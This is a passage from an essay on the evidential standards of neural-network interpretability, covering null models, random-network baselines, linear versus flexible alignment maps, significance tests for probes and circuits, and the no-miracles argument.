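The result for random networks on the pairs task is the best of five attempts with the most flexible map, so a typical attempt may have done worse. The results on names are harder to dismiss, because with a nonlinear map the algorithm aligned perfectly with random models of every size. It also aligned with the trained models that had failed to learn the task, though less well than with random ones. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the activations of small models become too similar late in training for the map to tell inputs apart.

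An untrained network is an awkward null model for the claim that a network uses some piece of information, but a much better one for the claim that a network carries out an algorithm that solves the task. A network that can't solve the task can't be carrying out such an algorithm, so a perfect score on the causal test is a false positive. If success means at least 95 percent accuracy with the most flexible map, random Pythia models pass at least as readily as trained ones, so by Bayes' theorem a pass shouldn't change anyone's mind about whether a model has the algorithm.

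The flexibility needed to pass also changed over training. The 410-million-parameter model started to get the task right at around step 3,000. A nonlinear map with eight layers was near-perfect from the beginning, while maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. The linear map roughly followed the model's accuracy. Measurements of description length gave a similar result for probes: training made information easier to extract, even if a large probe could always extract it. But nobody settled how flexible a probe should be, and Sutter and colleagues think alignment maps have the same unsolved problem.

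Flexible maps failed in two cases. One was an algorithm for the pairs task that copies the first item and then computes the answer in a single step. All three kinds of map scored around 50 percent on it, although the theorem suggests that a suitable map exists. Further experiments led Sutter and colleagues to attribute this to the limited size of their nonlinear map. The theorem's claim about "any algorithm" is therefore considerably stronger than what training achieved.

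The other failure, on new names, is more useful. In the main experiment, the held-back sentences could contain the same names as the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested the map on entirely different names, accuracy was low. A map that had found the model's representation of who gives the ball should work for any names, so the low accuracy suggests that this one had learned particular names instead. Hewitt and Liang's control task depends on the same difference between memorizing words and finding something that carries over to new ones.

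### Many explanations of one small network

A search can turn up many explanations even without the flexibility that a trained map can hide, which can be a lot. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to list and test every candidate explanation. A typical network had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, and it learned XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

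The circuit-first search goes through the possible subnetworks, keeps those that compute XOR with the rest of the network removed, and labels each remaining neuron with a logic gate that fits its activations. The algorithm-first search starts with a formula for XOR and looks for neurons that represent its intermediate steps. A formula passes only if some assignment of those steps to neurons achieves perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

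In the main example, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They had 45,543 labellings in total, an average of about 536 each. The algorithm-first search found 159 perfect placements for just two formulas. In a second network, 59 circuits had 114,230 labellings in total, and 4 of 56 formulas passed the intervention test.

There are so many labellings partly because one neuron can fit several gates. In a circuit from the second network, a threshold of 0.321 on one neuron separates the case where both inputs are 0 from the other three, so the neuron fits NOR ("neither"). A threshold of −0.003 separates the case where both inputs are 1, so the same neuron also fits NAND ("not both"). The rest of the circuit can fit either gate. These labellings have to be consistent with the activations, but they don't have to pass an intervention test.

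The intervention test is much more selective, but its results still illustrate Howson's point. Suppose exactly one of the 56 formulas correctly describes the second network, and it is among the 4 that passed. Then only 3 of the 55 wrong formulas passed, a false-positive rate of about 5 percent. But the base rate is 1 in 56, so a formula that passes has only a 25 percent chance of being the right one. A researcher who tried one of the four, found a perfect score and stopped would have no evidence that three other formulas also pass.

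However, the four formulas are less different than they look. One computes "at least one" and "not both" and requires both results to be true. Another computes "both" and "neither" and requires both results to be false. These are the same calculation with 0 and 1 swapped, and they use the same pairs of neurons. The remaining two add a redundant step. All four agree on whether the network separately detects that at least one input is on and that both are. It is still unclear which neurons carry out the calculation, because each formula has at least two perfect placements.

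Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labellings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one placement. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the numbers, presumably because it had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits after searching only its last few layers. These results don't establish how many explanations a language model would have, because nobody can list them all.

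Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations in random networks that happened to compute a logic gate without any training. This differs from Sutter and colleagues' result because a network that computes a gate by luck still computes it somehow, and one of the explanations may well describe how. Such a success is a false positive for the claim that training produced the mechanism, but not necessarily for the claim that the network contains it.

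Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that someone who wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so. That is reasonable, but the no-miracles argument is an inference from success to truth. If two incompatible explanations succeed equally well, at least one of them is false, and defenders of the argument need a reason to think that false explanations seldom succeed. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, since Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity failed to single one out. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

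### Restricting the map

The obvious response to Sutter and colleagues' theorem is to forbid complicated maps, and they agree that the problem doesn't arise if maps have to be linear. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the activations for the base and the source. With a rotation or reflection, swapping some of the coordinates always produces

$$h' = h_b + P(h_s - h_b)$$

where $P$ projects onto the directions assigned to the variable. Training can choose those directions, but it can't send a given combination of inputs wherever it likes. The change has to be a part of the actual difference between the two sets of activations, and the rest of the network has to respond to it correctly. There is no room for the lookup table.

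The usual justification for linear maps is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information along directions, or in flat subspaces, of their activations. Geiger and colleagues formulate it precisely within the theory of causal abstraction, so researchers can state it openly as an extra assumption. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for it, reporting no known variable that a pretrained large language model represents nonlinearly and that interventions have shown to matter. Smaller networks provide counterexamples, including recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols in a clearly nonlinear way.

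The absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it sounds, because researchers who search with linear maps will mostly find linear representations. Sutter and colleagues similarly complain that tests which assume a hypothesis can't do much to confirm it. They find it intuitive that the linear map's close match with the model's accuracy favours the hypothesis, but admit they can't formalise this.

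For a no-miracles argument, though, it may not matter much whether the hypothesis is true. The argument depends on a test that false explanations seldom pass. If a network represents a variable nonlinearly, a linear map will probably miss it, but that is a false negative. Suppose a linear test passes half of the true explanations and 5 percent of the false ones, while a flexible test passes all of the true ones and 90 percent of the false ones. Passing the linear test multiplies the odds that an explanation is true by 10, while passing the flexible test multiplies them by only about 1.1. A pass on the linear test is therefore much stronger evidence, even though that test misses half of the true explanations.

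These rates are invented, and real ones have to come from experiments. Sutter and colleagues' results are encouraging, since the linear map came close to perfect accuracy on names only for the fully trained model. But the map was sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so they suspect that even a linear map may learn part of the task. They also cite earlier studies in which causal abstraction methods did better than chance on random models. Random networks may therefore pass a lenient linear test even though they seem to fail a demanding one, so researchers still need to report how well the same search does on a random network. They need a similar baseline for the causal-editing test for sparse autoencoders.

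A random network is also the easiest kind of false case to reject. A trained network that solves the task in some other way is harder, because it contains many directions that affect its output, and a search may combine them into something that behaves like the variable it was looking for. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps can do this by linking features that are causally unrelated. In one of its cases, a map more flexible than a rotation makes the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb is singular or plural. The number of an English verb doesn't depend on its subject's gender, so an explanation that relied on this result would be wrong about the model even though the intervention had the predicted effect. The paper still recommends flexible maps when simpler ones fail, as rotations did on some of the harder tasks, but with careful checks for spurious pathways.

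In an earlier dispute about similar cases, Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that altering a subspace can change a model's behaviour by activating a normally dormant pathway, creating the illusion that the mechanism has been found. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) objects that their definition of an illusion would also include intuitive and desirable explanations. According to Méloux and colleagues, the reply also argues that such explanations remain useful for prediction and control. Again, this is a good defence of the method as a tool, but it doesn't show that a successful intervention reveals the mechanism the model normally uses.

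### Explanations fixed before the test

A successful intervention is strong evidence for an explanation if a false one would probably have failed the test, and searching among candidates makes that failure less likely. If each false explanation has a 1 percent chance of passing, a researcher who tests one will seldom be fooled, but one who tries 200 independent candidates and reports the best has an 87 percent chance of finding at least one that passes. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to adjust the map thousands of times in whatever direction improves the score, rather than trying candidates one at a time. Holding back some interventions for the final test helps only if the map can't pass them using what it memorized, and it evidently could when the training and test sets contained the same names.

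The Othello experiments provide stronger evidence. Li and colleagues, and later Nanda and colleagues, trained their probes to read the board without using the effects of any edits. They then altered the activations and compared the model's moves with the rules of the game. They could choose how strongly to edit, but this did not give them enough freedom to fit the correct moves for Li and colleagues' 2,000 test positions, half of which no legal game can reach.

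Researchers who have used a flexible search can still obtain equally strong evidence. After training the map, they can freeze both it and the algorithm, then predict the results of new kinds of interventions, such as those using sentences with unfamiliar names. They can then repeat the whole procedure, including the search, on random networks. If the predictions hold for the trained network but fail for the random ones, the flexibility of the search no longer explains the success, and it is again reasonable to say that a false explanation would have needed a lot of luck.

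A new test can separate rival explanations only if they predict different results. An XOR network has four possible inputs, so each variable has only 16 pairs of base and source. Every explanation that passed Méloux and colleagues' intervention test gives the right answer on every pair, so repeating those interventions cannot separate them. To choose between two placements of the same formula, a researcher needs an intervention for which the placements predict different outputs, such as one that alters a neuron that only one of them uses.

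## A randomized BERT and the case for significance tests

Most of the experiments so far compared a trained network with only a few random ones, so they don't establish how large a gap should count as evidence of learning. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Maxime Méloux, Giada Dirupo and their colleagues propose a significance test in which a researcher applies the same method to many random networks and counts how many do as well as the trained one.

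They illustrate the need for it with a BERT given random weights, which they ran on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. Some principal components of the activations, the directions along which activations vary most, correlated with the sentiment of the review at p-values below 0.05. A probe also predicted the sentiment of sentences it wasn't trained on better than chance. Researchers who found this in a trained BERT might well have concluded that it had learned to represent sentiment.

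The title refers to *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, a brain-scan study in which Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) showed a dead salmon pictures of people in social situations and found apparent responses in its brain. A scan measures about 130,000 small volumes of tissue, so some will almost certainly seem to respond by chance unless researchers correct for the number of comparisons.

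The comparison with the salmon fits only the first of the two BERT results, the one about components. Their p-values were not corrected for multiple comparisons, and if someone tests 100 components that have nothing to do with sentiment, about five will pass at the 0.05 level. Chance does not explain the probe's result in the same way, because a chance pattern in the training sentences would not help the probe classify new ones. The probe probably succeeds because a random BERT, like an untrained LSTM, keeps different words distinguishable, so the probe can learn that "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews. The random BERT's activations therefore contain information about the reviews, whereas a dead salmon's brain contains none about the pictures. Correcting for multiple comparisons is enough to fix the salmon result, but the probe's result needs to be compared with results from other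 random networks.

### Ranking the trained network among random ones

The test starts with a statistic, such as probe accuracy. The researcher calculates it for the trained network, then randomizes the weights $B$ times and repeats the whole method each time, including training a new probe. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the trained network's result and $T_b$ is the result for random network $b$, the p-value is

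$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}}{B + 1}$$

If 3 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. The 4 and the 101 both include the trained network. If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking, so it would come first with probability 1/101. That is the smallest p-value that 100 randomizations can produce. With 20 randomizations, the smallest is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just low enough to pass at the 0.05 level.

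*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* claims that no artefacts of this kind can remain if the researcher randomizes all the weights. This is too strong, since about one random network in 20 will still pass a significance test at the 0.05 level. But that rate is known and fairly low, whereas nearly every random network might pass a test that only compares it with guessing.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues tried the test on three properties, with 100 randomizations for each. For sentiment, they trained linear probes on 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than the random networks. The advantage over the random networks did grow in the later layers. For parts of speech, they used 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers passed the test, and the effects were much smaller than when the baseline was always giving the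 most common tag. They caution that the other layers don't lack part-of-speech information, since much of it is already available from the word vectors.

The third property was the location of places in the world. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2024 that linear probes could read locations from language models, and the new experiment repeated one of their tests on Pythia-160M. Even at the last layer, a probe on the random network explained about 38 percent of the variance in the coordinates. The trained network's final layers still scored about 25 standard deviations above the random networks, which is very strong evidence that training added something.

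The p-value alone would not show how strong this evidence is. With 100 randomizations, the p-value is 0.0099 whether the trained network narrowly beats all the random ones or beats them by 25 standard deviations. Researchers therefore also need to report the size of the gap.

BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite this result. The researchers averaged each sentence's activations, which may hide how its words combine. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, the gap between trained and random models widened with fewer labels, so the test might also have a different result if the statistic were accuracy with only a few dozen labels, or Voita and Titov's description length.

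### What a passed test does for the odds

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as good as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. It is a mistake to treat it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and Howson found this mistake in the no-miracles argument.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 claims that training put some property into a network, and 10 percent of them are true. Their test has a power of 0.8, meaning that it detects 80 percent of the true claims, and the threshold is 0.05. Of the 100 true claims, 80 pass. Of the 900 false ones, 45 pass. The probability that a passing claim is true is therefore

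$$\frac{80}{80 + 45} = 0.64$$

If only 1 percent of the claims were true, it would be 14 percent, although the test would be exactly as good.

The randomization test supports the first premise of the no-miracles argument by limiting how often a random network passes, but it can't supply the prior probability.

Testing many claims creates a separate problem. If a researcher tests 20 false claims and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

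$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Both figures are 64 percent by coincidence. The first is the probability that a claim is true given that it passed, which depends on the base rate, while the second is calculated on the assumption that every claim is false.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each claim needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less, and the chance of any false positive falls to just under 5 percent. But 100 randomizations can't produce a p-value below 0.0099, so no claim could pass. The researcher would need at least 399 randomizations for 20 tests, or 239 for one test on each of BERT's 12 layers.

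Another option is to compare the best layer of the trained network with the best layer of each random one. This gives every random network as many chances to succeed as the trained one, and it works even though the layers are not independent. It needs no extra randomizations, but it tests only whether the best layer stands out, not which other layers do.

The way examples are selected can guarantee a success before any test is run. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines latents from sparse autoencoders on two Pythia models and selects the 150 top-ranked from each autoencoder. All of them clear the threshold for selection, but the researchers do not count this as a result, because the ranking ensured it. To avoid rewarding latents that look good only on the text used to choose them, they selected latents on one set of passages and judged them on another. They had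 first ranked latents by how often they were active, but the resulting "most interpretable" latents all responded mainly to "the".

### Testing circuits against random circuits

A researcher can also keep the trained network and randomize the explanation. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, did this for circuits. They treated a transformer as a graph whose nodes are its MLP layers and its attention heads, which move information between positions. A circuit is a subset of the connections between these nodes. To run a circuit alone, they usually replaced the values carried by the connections outside it with values from a similar input that lacked the key information.

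They tested six circuits. For two of them the correct answer was known, because a compiler called Tracr had built the transformers from short programs. Researchers had found the other four in trained models:

- Induction continues a sequence that appeared earlier, as in completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".
- Indirect object identification picks the person who receives something in a sentence about two people.
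- Greater-than completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.
- Docstring predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function.

Three of the tests are strict. The equivalence test requires the circuit to outperform the full model between 40% and 60% of the time. The independence test removes the circuit and requires the remaining network's performance to be unrelated to the full model's. The minimality test checks for connections that matter no more than ones added at random.

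| Circuit | Inputs on which it beat the model | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Same performance by design | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Pass | Pass |
| Indirect object | 24% | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Reports conflict |

None of the four discovered circuits is equivalent to its model. The main results list the docstring circuit as passing the minimality test, but according to an appendix, fewer than half of its connections stood out from the random ones. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of the connections from the indirect-object circuit and about half from the greater-than circuit without making either noticeably less faithful.

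In these strict tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good, so a circuit passes when the test fails to find a problem. A small dataset therefore makes passing easier, and the induction dataset had only 40 sequences. The Bonferroni correction that Shi and colleagues apply to the minimality test also makes passing easier, because it requires stronger evidence before calling any connection unnecessary. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real problem, so the induction circuit's pass on the independence test is hard to interpret.

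The other two tests compare the circuit with 100 random circuits. To pass the sufficiency test, it must match the full model's behaviour more closely than at least 96 of them do. That is statistically significant evidence that it would beat more than 90 percent of random circuits. The induction and docstring circuits passed against random circuits with 30 percent of the model's connections, and the other two passed even against random circuits with 90 percent.

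A circuit passes the partial necessity test if removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when they could come from anywhere in the model. Shi and colleagues conclude that the circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random parts of the network.

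That conclusion seems right, but researchers found these circuits by searching for parts of the model that mattered for the task, and nobody selected the random circuits that way. If a search considered many candidates, a fairer test would compare its result with the best of equally many random circuits.

### Which null model suits which claim

The null model should lack the claimed property and otherwise resemble the trained network as closely as possible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several null models and notes that they suit different questions. The table matches some of these models to the claims they can be used to test.

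| Claim | Null model |
|---|---|
| The activations have information about the labels | Same network, shuffled labels |
| Training the whole network made a property easier to read | All weights random, including the word vectors |
| Training the layers above the word vectors did so | Random layers, trained word vectors kept |
| Training one particular block did so | Only that block's weights random |
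| The model learned the property late in training | An earlier checkpoint of the same model |
| Individual neurons correspond to the property | Trained activations, randomly rotated |

For the second and third claims, the researcher also has to choose the scale of the random weights. A network's actual initial weights are the natural choice for measuring everything that training changed. But training often changes the size of the weights, and some methods are sensitive to size. For instance, a probe with a penalty on large weights can fit the same pattern with smaller weights, and so a smaller penalty, when the activations are larger. Random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, which Heap and colleagues used in some of their Pythia models, remove much of that difference. They are a better null model for the claim that training arranged the weights in a useful way,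 but a worse one for the total effect of training, because they keep the changes training made to the mean and variance.

A null model can also be impossible to beat. Rotating an activation vector $h$ by a matrix $Q$ gives $Qh$, and a linear probe can undo the rotation by using $AQ^\top$ in place of $A$, since $AQ^\top Qh = Ah$. The probe's accuracy will be the same for every rotation, so the p-value will be 1 however much the network has learned. Rotation is suitable for testing a claim about individual neurons, because it mixes the neurons together but keeps everything that a linear probe could read from the whole layer.

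The more common error is to choose a null model that is too easy to beat. Suppose someone had tested Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM, on whose activations a probe reached 93.8 percent accuracy on parts of speech, against 100 sets of shuffled labels. A probe trained on shuffled labels would do about as badly as always guessing the most common tag, so the untrained network would almost certainly have gotten the lowest possible p-value, 0.0099, the same as the trained language model. A score of 94 percent would be astonishing if the activations had no connection with parts of speech. But someone who doubts that the network learned grammar can accept that there is a connection, so the p-value gives them no reason to change their mind.

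### Testing against rival explanations

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues think beating a random network is a weak test. A trained network differs from a random one in many ways, most of which have nothing to do with the proposed mechanism. They want researchers to test an explanation against specific, plausible alternatives. If the claim is that BERT represents the sentiment of a sentence, one alternative is that its activations just record which positive and negative words appear. The two explanations make different predictions about "not a bad film", so a researcher could compare them on sentences like that.

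*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, similarly separates claims that a feature predicts or controls behaviour from claims about how the unmodified model works. In its example, input A produces the activations (2, 0, 1) and input B produces (0, 0, 0). The model's output is the sum of the second and third activations, which is 1 for A and 0 for B.

Suppose a researcher takes the part of A's activations that lies along the direction (1, 1, 0) and copies it into B. B's activations become (1, 1, 0) and its output becomes 1, like A's. A's second activation is 0, so its output comes entirely from the third, but the copying makes the direction seem to explain it. Swapping the activations one at a time would expose the mistake, because only the third changes B's output. A comparison with random networks might not expose it, because the misleading direction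 does control the trained model.

To make comparisons like these systematic, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher specifies a set of candidate explanations, a distribution $\mu$ of questions about the network, and a measure $D$ of how wrong an answer is. If $a_q$ is the network's actual answer to question $q$ and $\hat{a}_q(e)$ is the answer that explanation $e$ predicts, the explanation's expected error is

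$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D\big(a_q, \hat{a}_q(e)\big)\right]$$

Interchange intervention accuracy is a special case in which each question is about what the network outputs after an interchange intervention. $D$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the accuracy is $1 - L(e)$. Since researchers can ask only finitely many questions, they should report how uncertain the estimate is and which other explanations do equally well.

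A small example shows why the choice of questions matters. A network receives 0 or 1, two internal units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A, where B is set to 0, gives the right output for both inputs, as do a circuit with only B and a circuit with both. Preferring the simplest circuit leaves the two single-unit circuits tied. But if the researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, and the circuit with only B wrongly predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both.

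A researcher using this approach can still choose questions or candidates that favour a preferred explanation. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues accept this and ask only that researchers disclose their choices. They exempt exploratory work that aims to produce hypotheses, which is reasonable as long as someone later tests those hypotheses on new data.

They also suggest a Bayesian version, the only part of the proposal that directly addresses Howson's objection. The researcher gives each candidate explanation a prior probability and updates it on the network's behaviour. If two explanations make the same predictions, their relative odds never change, which shows that the evidence can't separate them. The prior could reflect a preference for simple explanations or the results of related studies. But simplicity is not a base rate, and related studies can supply one only if they include the failures.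 The paper also recommends pre-registration, which would help with that.

### Whether there is one true mechanism

Realists such as Ayonrinde and Jaburi want to find the explanation that matches what the network really does. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues say that no single explanation of a network is correct for every purpose. But once the researcher has fixed the questions, the candidates and the measure of error, they say, which explanation is best is an objective matter. They add that realists can still accept their proposal. Realists need evidence that singles out the one true mechanism, so they have at least as much reason as anyone to check whether other explanations fit equally well.

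Realists can take some encouragement from the network with two copying units. Three circuits seemed equally good only because the first questions were too limited. Two interventions were enough to identify the one that matched the network. Adding questions can only reduce the number of explanations that answer all of them perfectly. Researchers can also intervene on any part of a neural network, which gives them an advantage over most other scientists.

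For a large model, however, an explanation that correctly answered every question about every activation would have to be as detailed as the model itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject a complete trace of the calculation as trivial, so they too must allow a good explanation to leave things out. An explanation that leaves things out will get some questions wrong, and which explanation is most accurate can depend on how much weight each question gets. Realists then need a reason to prefer one weighting, and that reason can't depend on what a particular researcher wants to know.
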